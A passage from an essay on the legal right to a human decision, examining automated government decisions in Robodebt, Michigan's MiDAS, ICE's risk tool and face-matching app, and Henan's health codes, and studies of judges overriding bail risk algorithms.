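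He found plenty of moral argument in the preambles and drafting records of recent laws, which refer to dignity, arbitrariness and unaccountable power. He also found that the right is spreading well beyond Europe.

| Instrument | What it gives the person | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| African Union's Malabo Convention (2014) | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects | Covers only processing meant to evaluate personal characteristics |
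| EU's Article 22 (2016) | The same right, for a wider range of processing | Exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and consent |
| Council of Europe's Convention 108+ (2018) | A right to have one's views considered | Had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed in December 2023 |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | An explanation, and a right to reject a solely automated decision | Only where the effect is significant |
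| White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | A chance to opt out and reach a person | Not binding, and since abandoned |

As Shany says, the right to a human decision is no longer peculiar to French or European law, but the instruments give people quite different rights. Chinese law lets a person refuse an automated decision, while Convention 108+ entitles her only to have her views taken into account, and its wording does not clearly rule out having software read them. Shany acknowledged that states had not settled which decisions the right covers, how much human involvement it requires, or whether it is a ban, an opt-out or an appeal, and the answers would determine whether the man in the cell spent the weekend there.

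Shany also conceded that the drafters of these laws seldom claimed broad international support for the right, though he expected that to change. Britain has since loosened its rule, and the European Commission has proposed loosening the EU's. Two years after making that prediction, Shany was more cautious. He found that most recent instruments fall short of human rights law because they are not binding, offer generous exceptions or let people waive their protection. He recommended starting with a non-binding text.

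His proposed right would cover some version of all four losses, since it applies to criminal cases, immigration status, medical treatment and welfare. He criticises the exceptions in Article 22 as too generous, and he would not let a defendant consent to a purely automated criminal judgment or a patient consent to an automated decision about life or death. In these respects, his proposal goes further than current law.

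He asks for less on timing, since an accessible and effective appeal to a human could satisfy his proposed right. Governments could also limit the right where doing so was lawful, necessary and proportionate. That is reasonable for his examples, parking tickets and tax calculations. But it would protect a destitute welfare recipient less than *Goldberg*, which requires a hearing before benefits are cut off, and it could protect a detainee less than Article 9 of the Covenant, which already guarantees him a judge without his having to appeal. A government that wanted to automate detention might argue that the newer right had replaced the older one because it was written for automated decisions, so any new text would need a clause to prevent this.

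Some doubts are about the right to a human decision itself. Shany notes that many human rights lawyers fear that new rights devalue existing ones. *The right to human decision* adds that people and AI systems increasingly decide together, which will make it harder to tell whether a state has complied. Courts have managed a similar problem in the law of arrest by asking whether the officer was independent, heard the detainee and could release him. They could ask the same questions about an official who works with software.

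States widely agree that people should be able to reach a human about a serious automated decision, but they agree much less on whether a human must approve the decision before it takes effect. A narrower right, requiring a person's approval before an automated decision could deprive anyone of liberty, movement, bodily integrity or basic income, would protect people better. Fewer governments would sign it, because they would have to pay for staff at night and on weekends.

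## What happened when the human was removed or only signed off

Paying staff to approve every deprivation is worthwhile only if it would prevent serious mistakes. Five cases since 2013 give some idea of when it would. In Australia and Michigan, governments used software to accuse welfare recipients of owing money, with little or no human checking. American immigration officers use a risk tool and a face-matching app to help decide whom to detain. In the Chinese province of Henan, officials used pandemic software to stop people from travelling.

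### Robodebt

Robodebt compared the earnings that Australian welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the scheme issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. A tax return doesn't show when someone earned the money, so the scheme spread the total evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

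A simplified example shows how averaging creates a false debt. A student works in a warehouse for ten fortnights, earning A$1,300 in each, and claims no benefit. She then returns to her course and claims A$500 a fortnight for the other sixteen fortnights of the year. Under the rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. Her tax return shows A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight.

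| In each fortnight she claimed | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$150 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$350 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$150 |

She reported her earnings correctly and received what she was entitled to, but the false debt comes to A$2,400 over sixteen fortnights. Averaging counted wages she earned while off benefits as income in weeks when she was receiving them.

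Robodebt's method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. In The Conversation, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on Robodebt explained that many people on benefits have uneven earnings, especially students, because the academic and tax years start at different times.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

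Recipients could see the mistake because they knew when they had worked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. Meanwhile, some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. A successful appeal could help the recipient who brought it, but the agency kept averaging other recipients' income.

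In 2019 a court ruled that the scheme was unlawful, and the next year the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion (The New Daily, 2023). Most of that sum was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after the victims' lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the Royal Commission.

A human deciding each case would have prevented these debts only if she could reject the method used to calculate them. The staff who rushed notices through could have taken more care, but even a careful official would have billed the student A$2,400 if her instructions were to divide the student's annual earnings by 26. Neither an official who needed evidence of the student's earnings in each fortnight nor a program with the student's payslips would have sent that bill.

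The Royal Commission's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The most important missing safeguard was therefore a rule that the government must have evidence before it claims a debt. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, public servants, victims and lawyers repeatedly raised concerns, which ministers dismissed or ignored. The ministers' political opponents made that statement, but the tribunal's decisions show that the government had ample warning.

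### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had strong financial reasons to automate. The University of Michigan (2024) recounts that unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3 per cent in the Great Recession and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Around this time, the state's Auditor General found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired private companies to build MiDAS, a system that checked eligibility and looked for fraud.

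MiDAS searched for claims in which the worker's information differed from the employer's. When it found one, it issued a finding of fraud "without any human intervention", as the law professor Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015). A difference between two records can show that one is wrong, but not which one or whether anybody lied. A worker may have misremembered the date of her last shift, or the employer may have mistyped it.

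The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Someone MiDAS wrongly flagged for fraudulently taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalty, before interest. In 2014 the agency made more than 26,000 findings of fraud, over five times its yearly average.

Estimates of the number of wrong findings differ because the reviews covered different groups of cases. According to Government Technology, the agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015, when MiDAS ran without human backup. At the time of that acknowledgment, the agency was still reviewing about 28,000 other findings that had involved some human work. Charette (2018), in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 34,000, close to Huq's figure.

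Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports an error rate of 92 per cent, based on a state audit showing that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so the rate among everyone accused could be lower. But it was probably not much lower, because Huq's figure of about 85 per cent covers automated findings whether or not anyone appealed.

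Gray, who ran a project that gave unemployed workers legal help, noticed a surge in fraud cases soon after MiDAS arrived. He told Michigan Public (2015) that the system had replaced human adjudicators. A right to have a human review a decision afterwards only helps people who know about the decision, and many people were slower to find out that the agency had accused them. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice, so people missed the deadline to appeal.

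MiDAS is the strongest of the five cases for requiring a human to decide. Of its 40,195 automated findings, about 6,000 were correct and 34,000 were false. If staff had reviewed them all, kept every correct one and cut the error rate to the 44 per cent recorded where humans took part, about 4,700 false accusations would have remained. If they had mistakenly dropped some of the correct findings, the same error rate would mean even fewer false ones. This estimate is rough, because the humans may have handled easier cases, but the reduction is so large that human review would probably have helped a great deal.

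Reviewers would still have needed evidence to check. MiDAS reopened cases from as far back as 2007, and according to a 2014 report quoted by Government Technology, source documents for converted cases were often no longer available. A reviewer without those documents could protect the claimant only by dropping the accusation. The rules would have to allow this, even if the agency lost some money to people who had cheated.

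In the autumn of 2015, the agency said employees would begin double-checking the system's findings. But the next year, state auditors still told the agency to explain more clearly why it was accusing people of fraud (FOX 17, 2016). An employee can miss the same innocent explanation as the software if the claimant doesn't know she needs to give one.

### The risk tool that stopped recommending release

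US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, introduced the Risk Classification Assessment in 2013 to help decide whom to hold while an immigration court considers their deportation. According to *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), an officer interviewed each person and entered the answers. The software combined them with criminal and immigration records and rated the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high.

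It used these ratings to produce one of four results: release, detention with the option to pay a bond and leave, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. The officer had to agree with the result or give reasons for disagreeing, and then a supervisor made the final decision.

In February 2015, during the Obama administration, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend bond. It also weighted the date of entry so heavily that nobody who had entered without authorisation since the start of 2014 could be rated a low flight risk, whatever their ties to the community. In June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the recommendation to release. After that, the tool could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor.

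Judge Hellerstein (2020), in *Velesaca v. Decker*, considered figures for ICE's New York office before and after the second change.

| Outcome in the New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 16% | Under 2% |
| Offered bond | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| People rated low risk whom ICE detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

If the earlier rates had continued, about 1,980 of the roughly 6,800 people in the later period would have been free to leave, some of them after paying a bond, but only 113 were. If the people ICE arrested were similar in the two periods, roughly 1,900 people lost a chance of release because of the change in a little over two years. ICE argued that many of them had criminal records. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not shown that this changed suddenly around 2017, and that arrests of people without a criminal background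 had risen.

The Intercept (2020) reported the lawsuit's claim that the New York office had departed from the tool's result less than 1 per cent of the time since 2017. Override rates from before the tool changed suggest that automation bias does not explain this. In February 2017 supervisors overrode about 15 per cent of the recommendations for people who posed a low risk to public safety. By May they were overriding almost 40 per cent, and detaining people whom the tool had recommended releasing. Overrides fell quickly in June, once the tool stopped recommending release for anyone.

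Koulish and Evans conclude that the supervisors had in effect trained the software. ICE judged the tool by how often staff overrode it, which gave the designers a reason to match its results to what supervisors already wanted. The new administration's orders may have caused both the overrides and the redesign, so the figures don't prove that the overrides led to the redesign. But they show that supervisors rejected the software's advice when it favoured release.

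Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation. The New York Civil Liberties Union requested the records that July and sued to get them. Its lawyers used the data to challenge the practice in February 2020.

ICE argued that the decision in every case lay "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel" and that officers considered each person individually. Judge Hellerstein accepted that the law required this, but found that the agency's own data strongly suggested it had a policy of releasing almost nobody. He ordered the New York office to return to its practices from before June 2017.

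He also rejected the argument that detainees could wait for an immigration judge, because a later hearing could not undo the harm of being detained until then. José Velesaca, the named plaintiff, waited 25 days for his first appearance. According to the lawsuit, about 40 per cent of detainees who got a bond hearing were released on bond, which suggests that an independent official often disagreed with ICE. The immigration judge refused Velesaca bond because of his record of drink-driving.

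The order did not end the practice. The plaintiffs' lawyers later told the court that ICE was still using the altered tool, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. A 2022 settlement required officers to consider release in every case it covered, record their assessment of each person, and complete training on its terms. Over the next three years, the New York office released 0.8 per cent of people and offered bond to 0.4 per cent, Newsday reports.

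In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that the office was violating the settlement and had not measurably changed its practices. He required a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by a day for every day the office failed to comply, according to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

Two people already decided each of these cases, so requiring a human decision would not have prevented the detentions. The government has also achieved much the same result without software. In mid-2025 it declared that anyone who had entered the country without inspection must stay in detention with no chance of bond. NYCLU's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Against Trump Administration’s New Mandatory Detention Policy* reports that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has since rejected this policy.

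### Mobile Fortify

An ICE officer using Mobile Fortify points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches for a match among about 200 million images. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that the officer then sees information including a name, a date of birth, a nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation. People cannot refuse the scan. The system keeps their photographs for 15 years, even if they are US citizens, according to an internal government document obtained by 404 Media.

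The app supplies an identity, and the officer decides whether to detain the person. How much the officer protects that person depends on what he may do when other evidence contradicts the match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told him that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of someone's status. According to his account in Common Dreams, an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app indicated that its holder was not a citizen. This is a political opponent's report of what officials said, which is weaker evidence than a written instruction. The American Civil Liberties Union qualified its condemnation of the practice with "if true" and noted in its newsletter that American police widely recognise the need to treat face-recognition results with care.

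Matches need such care because the database is so large. If the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people with probability *q*, and the person in front of the officer is not among the *N* images, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*,

provided that the comparisons are independent. Even if *q* were one in a billion, searching 200 million images would produce a false match for about 18 per cent of such people. The app's real error rate on the street may be higher or lower, but a rate that sounds tiny for one comparison can still be dangerous in a search of this size.

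In Oregon in 2025, officers twice used a facial recognition app to identify a woman who was already in detention. The app gave two different names, both wrong. The incident became public in 2026, when 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reported testimony by an official from Customs and Border Protection, which also uses the app. The conflicting names exposed the error, but a single scan would have given officers no such warning.

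A correct match can also mislead. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that published a guide to the app, points out that the records the app uses may be inaccurate. The app could correctly identify a man who has become a citizen but still show his old immigration status.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people officers detained because of a wrong match, and no court appears to have decided how much weight a match may carry. Some lawmakers have demanded that ICE stop using the app, according to LawHelpNY.

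An officer could prevent many mistakes by looking at a passport or telephoning a relative, but very few if he must treat the face match as conclusive. Adding a second officer, as the EU's AI Act requires for some face matches, would not help if she had to follow the same instruction.

### Red codes in Henan

During the Covid pandemic, people in China carried a health code on their phones and had to scan a code at every public place they entered (Fortune, 2022). A green result let them in, and a red one barred them from public places and public transport. According to Sixth Tone, the software was supposed to show red only for people with the virus or their close contacts.

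In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan froze withdrawals. In June, depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their savings, and many found their Covid health codes had turned red. Henan had no Covid risk areas at the time. The red codes kept some depositors from reaching the city and stopped others from moving around it or protesting outside the banking regulator.

Zhengzhou's Communist Party disciplinary body found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Only 446 of them had scanned a code in the city, so the other 871 lost some freedom of movement without reaching it. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* names Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin as the two senior members of the city's pandemic command who decided to assign the red codes. They told three other officials to carry out the decision.

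Depositors exposed the scheme by complaining online and to journalists. They had an advantage over someone with a wrong risk score because they could see that hundreds of people with the same grievance had received red codes at the same time. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the authorities opened an investigation within days and punished all five people the following week. In July, Sixth Tone found that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones.

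If software had applied the published health rules without interference, the depositors would have kept their green codes unless they had real contact with the virus. Requiring a human to approve each red code might have changed nothing, because the same five officials could have approved them. The three subordinates each had a chance to refuse, but none prevented the red codes.

The depositors needed a system that officials could not change without medical evidence, rather than more automation. The software let two officials stop 1,317 people from travelling, many of them in other places, which would once have required many police officers. A guard who saw a red code at a station had no obvious way of knowing that it was false.

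### Which faults a human in the loop would cure

In some of these cases no human checked the decision, in others a human only signed it, and in others a human abused the system. As set out earlier, oversight is effective only if the human can override the software, is informed, is free to disagree and intends to treat the person fairly. These four conditions help explain why requiring human approval would cure some of these faults but not others.

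| Case | Main fault | What was missing | Would requiring human approval have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Usually no human | Evidence of fortnightly earnings | Only if the human could reject averaging |
| MiDAS | No human | Anyone to ask why the records differed | Probably, in most cases |
| Risk Classification Assessment | Humans only signed | Willingness to release people | No, the rule already existed |
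| Mobile Fortify | A human may have to accept the match | Freedom to prefer other evidence | Not while a match is conclusive |
| Henan health codes | Humans abused the system | An intention to treat people fairly | No |

A human-in-the-loop rule works best when nobody has checked the decision and a little investigation would reveal the mistake. Michigan could have required an employee to contact the worker and the employer before accusing anyone of fraud. That would have taken time, but the agency collected enough in penalties to pay for many such checks. In Australia, the rule would also have had to specify what evidence officials needed, because otherwise they would have repeated the same faulty calculation.

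The rule has much less effect when a human already signs every decision. Engin and colleagues criticise such requirements for assuming that a person's formal presence is enough to make government accountable, and ICE's use of the risk tool is good evidence for their view. ICE could truthfully tell a court that a supervisor had made each final decision, even though that supervisor's office released almost nobody.

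The 2022 settlement required individual assessments, written records and training, yet the release rate stayed near 1 per cent. Those requirements were close to the meaningful involvement, beyond a signature, that supporters of human decisions may say they want. But the officers worked for an agency that wanted people detained, and more paperwork didn't change that. A prompt hearing before an independent immigration judge would have been more useful, since the judges were much more willing to grant bond. The first step is simpler for Mobile Fortify. ICE could tell its officers in writing that a match is only a lead and that they must consider evidence against it.

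Some reviewers defer too readily to software, a separate problem that experiments can measure. The immigration supervisors readily overrode the tool in early 2017. Training them to be more sceptical of software might only have led them to detain more people while the tool still recommended release.

Deliberate abuse calls for limits on the people who operate the system. Henan could have designed its system to show a red code only after a laboratory reported an infection or a health team recorded a close contact. The system could also have logged who changed each code and let someone outside the city government reverse the change. Feng and Zhang might still have found a doctor willing to enter false results, but they would have had to persuade that person to falsify 1,317 records.

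## Whether human reviewers improve decisions

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to catch software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Twenty of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to disagree with the software's advice. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. These suggest that a reviewer should be able to overrule the software, understand how it works and consider other evidence, but none defines "meaningful" precisely.

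Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He says that restricting solely automated decisions changes little, because a human already signs most high-stakes decisions, and that officials with real discretion tend to use it badly. He adds that the promise of oversight makes a poor tool easier to adopt and lets the people who chose it blame the reviewer. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a face match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

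Green would therefore require an agency to publish a written justification before using an algorithm, showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. The agency would test the arrangement in a laboratory, usually with members of the public and then with officials, and continue to monitor it in use. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

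### Following too much and overriding badly

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An officer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a suspect's threat to flee because the software raised no alert. She makes an error of commission if she detains a man with a high score despite a letter on her desk explaining why he missed his last hearing. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

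Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when people are explicitly told to check the machine. Explaining a recommendation, another obvious remedy, can make people trust it more when it is wrong. In one experiment, this happened even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Scores can also change which considerations people focus on. In simulated bail and sentencing cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk assessment. An officer who rejects a score might therefore still think less about the suspect's mother, alone at home, than if the officer had never seen it.

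People also override software selectively, for reasons that have little to do with whether its recommendations are right. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release people. The evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there use a tool to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. They also had the reports themselves, which may have helped them notice scores that made no sense.

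Most of this evidence is at least five years old, and some of it comes from volunteers who weren't making real decisions about anyone's liberty. More recent work is mostly about American courts. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This finding is about whether scores change judges' decisions, but for a right to a human decision, it matters more whether judges decide better than if the score were used alone.

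### Kentucky's judges

Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A law that took effect that month required them to consider the prediction and recommended that they not demand money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. They could still demand it if they disagreed.

According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by four, from 63 to 67 per cent. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform, found that its effects faded as judges returned to their old habits.

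The recommendation changed how judges set bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied decisions from 2011 to 2013 and found that judges spared low- and moderate-risk defendants money bail about 50 per cent more often after the reform. The release rate rose much less, presumably because many of these defendants would have paid the money anyway. Some of the increase in lenient decisions might have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the law required them to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

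The recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk. Albright argues that this happened because a recommendation changes who gets the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can say she followed the state's advice. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show what the judges were thinking.

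The reform increased the share of defendants given lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for black defendants. Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, so even if judges had always followed the tool's recommendation, black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the difference in the reform's effect arose because judges who saw more black defendants followed the recommendation less often. The difference is therefore weak evidence that individual judges treated black and white defendants differently, but letting judges override the tool still left black defendants worse off relative to white defendants.

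None of this shows whether the judges were wrong to disagree with the tool. A judge who kept someone in jail despite a low score may have had information that the tool did not use.

### Whether a judge improves on the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) tested how good judges' overrides were, using bail decisions made in one American city from October 2016 onwards. Like the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, it relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

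Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They suggest that these judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

Most of the judges therefore resembled the careless officer in the Friday-night example, who released flagged people at random. Suppose ten officers share the 2,500 flagged files equally and only one is careful. Together they spare 216 people a wrongful weekend in a cell and release 70 who then miss court, or about three people spared for each missed court date. That ratio would be nearly eight if all ten were careful and 2.6 if the police released everyone the tool flagged, so these officers do very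 little better than releasing everyone.

Judges may have good reasons for an override that are unrelated to risk. If they release people whose relatives cannot manage without them, for example, their overrides could look random in a study of misconduct alone. Such reasons might excuse some releases, but they are a poor excuse for overriding a recommendation to release someone, because the legal purpose of bail is to secure court appearance and public safety.

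A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared a judge's decisions with and without a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a crime and committing a violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial.

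| | Judge did not see the tool's output | Judge saw the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge agreed with the tool in 70 per cent of cases without seeing its output and in 76 per cent after seeing it. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25 per cent of cases with or without the tool, which recommended it in about 36 per cent.

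Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a signature bond as a mistake if the person then missed court or committed a crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. They couldn't observe the second kind of mistake, but random assignment solved this problem because the same share of people in each group should have been likely to behave well.

Suppose *N* of every 100 people in each group would come to court on a signature bond. Without the tool, the judge gives signature bonds to 70 people, of whom 60 come to court and 10 do not. The judge makes 10 mistakes by giving signature bonds to people who do not come and *N* − 60 by requiring cash bail from people who would have come, for a total of *N* − 50. With the tool, the judge gives signature bonds to 75 people, of whom 64 come and 11 do not, so the total is 11 + (*N* − 64), or *N* − 53. The judge therefore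 makes three fewer mistakes per 100 people with the tool, whatever *N* is.

In the real trial, the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), based on preliminary data from the same trial, had also found little overall effect, though there were tentative signs that the tool led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high risk scores.

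The tool never decided alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, they showed that it would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without bail. In a 2024 test, a language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. That test is too old to be good evidence about current models, and it did not examine a model advising a judge.

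Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm, while in Wisconsin an algorithm did worse than a judge. The studies used different tools in different places, but their results may also differ because of how the researchers counted mistakes. If every mistake counts equally, a strict tool does badly wherever most people behave well. The Friday-night tool wrongly detains 1,800 people and releases 300 who miss court, for a total of 2,100 mistakes, while releasing everyone would produce only 1,000. Yet the tool is good at telling apart people who will and won't miss court, since those it flags are seven times as likely to miss it as the rest.

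The Wisconsin tool may similarly have ranked people reasonably well but recommended cash bail for too many of them. If so, officials could correct much of the problem by raising the threshold once for everyone. The trial is therefore good evidence against letting the tool decide alone in its existing form, but weaker evidence that a judge must examine each case.

### Why an override rate proves little

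European data protection regulators warn in their guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. This concern is reasonable because a reviewer who never disagrees may not be reading the files, but a reviewer can also disagree often without improving decisions.

The careful officer in the Friday-night example released 610 of the 2,500 people the tool flagged. An officer who released 610 of them at random would have the same override rate.

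| | Careful officer | Officer choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people released | 610 | 610 |
| Override rate | 24% | 24% |
| Released people who come to court | 540 | 439 |
| Released people who miss court | 70 | 171 |
| Share of released people who come to court | 89% | 72% |

The last row distinguishes them. An officer's releases are useful only if the people she releases come to court more often than flagged people as a whole, 72 per cent of whom would. Once the police had learned that figure by releasing flagged people at random, they could assess each officer from ordinary court records. They could not do the same for an officer who detains people the tool would have released, as American immigration supervisors often did in early 2017.

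Green goes further and argues that if reviewers often override an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That is right when reviewers keep correcting the same fault, such as adjourned hearings recorded as missed. But some facts, such as the man's duty to his mother, may never be in the record, however good the algorithm is.

### What a reviewer needs

The studies suggest that for a review to change the right decisions, the reviewer needs enough time to find something out. Bail decisions often take only minutes, which is long enough for an officer to read a score but not to investigate it. Telephoning a relative to ask where court notices went might take a quarter of an hour, and longer at midnight. An agency should estimate how long its reviewers' inquiries will take and hire enough reviewers to make them, rather than divide the files among its existing staff.

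A reviewer also needs information that the software lacked, or she can only repeat its prediction. The judges who beat the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have used extra information about the defendant. Extra information can also mislead, as when a notorious crime by someone on bail makes a judge stricter with the next, unrelated defendant.

Almost all these field studies concern bail decisions, which require judges to predict the future. Review may work better in welfare cases, where caseworkers can often check facts about the past, such as when a claimant worked. The value of their review would then depend less on whether they predict better than the algorithm.

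Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. At the police station, the officer could read the file, speak to the man and record her own view before seeing his score. She would have to do this for everyone the police might detain, including people the software would have released immediately. The software could instead release those people first and show her only the remaining files, without scores, but she would then know that it had flagged the people in those files, so the method would lose some of its value.

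Reviewers need the power to reject a tool's advice, but evidence from courts suggests that this power achieves little by itself. Judges in Kentucky and Wisconsin rejected the tools' advice freely. In an agency with a strict chain of command, reviewers are more likely to lack this power. If the officer disagrees with the score, she should be able to release the man immediately. If she can only refer the case to a supervisor who returns on Monday, he stays in the cell.

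Agencies should not penalize officials for disagreeing with an algorithm. Albright's results suggest that officials already follow recommendations partly to avoid blame. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override. This may discourage careless overrides, but a tired officer will follow the score if that needs no paperwork. Agencies could require equally short reasons for following or overriding the score, and review a sample of detentions as closely as the releases that went wrong.

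More public pressure does not seem to improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The judges detained more people, but misconduct before trial changed little, which is evidence against the idea that the threat of removal makes officials decide better.

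Finally, the agency has to check that reviewers are reading the files. It can do this by seeding errors, which means adding files with known mistakes to the ordinary workload. Airport security does something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The police could prepare 20 fictitious files in which the software had counted an adjourned hearing as a missed one, and 20 similar files in which the score was sound. An officer who rejects 16 of the faulty scores and two of the sound ones is reading the files. One who rejects two of each is probably guessing, and one who rejects all 40 catches every error but isn't distinguishing faulty scores from sound ones.

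The test files that auditors seed among real cases should describe invented people, so that nobody stays in a cell because an officer failed a test. They should also be hard to recognise, or officers will take care only when they suspect a test. Seeding can test only judgments for which the auditor already knows the right answer. It can show whether an officer notices a wrong date, but not whether she is right that a man's duty to his mother outweighs a moderate risk that he will miss court.

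### Drop the reviewer, strengthen the review or forbid the algorithm

If most overrides are no better than random, an agency might save money and lose little by dropping its reviewers. The evidence for this is strongest where the algorithm can only release people. A Kentucky programme automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without requiring bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that it reduced total hours in detention by 43 per cent. The share of people who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance. Someone who cares a great deal about missed court dates might reject that trade-off, but the programme did not deprive anyone of liberty.

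None of these studies tested automatic detention. The Wisconsin results count against it, because following the tool would have meant requiring cash from more people who didn't need that incentive. Removing an ineffective reviewer from such a system saves a salary but doesn't reduce the number of people wrongly detained.

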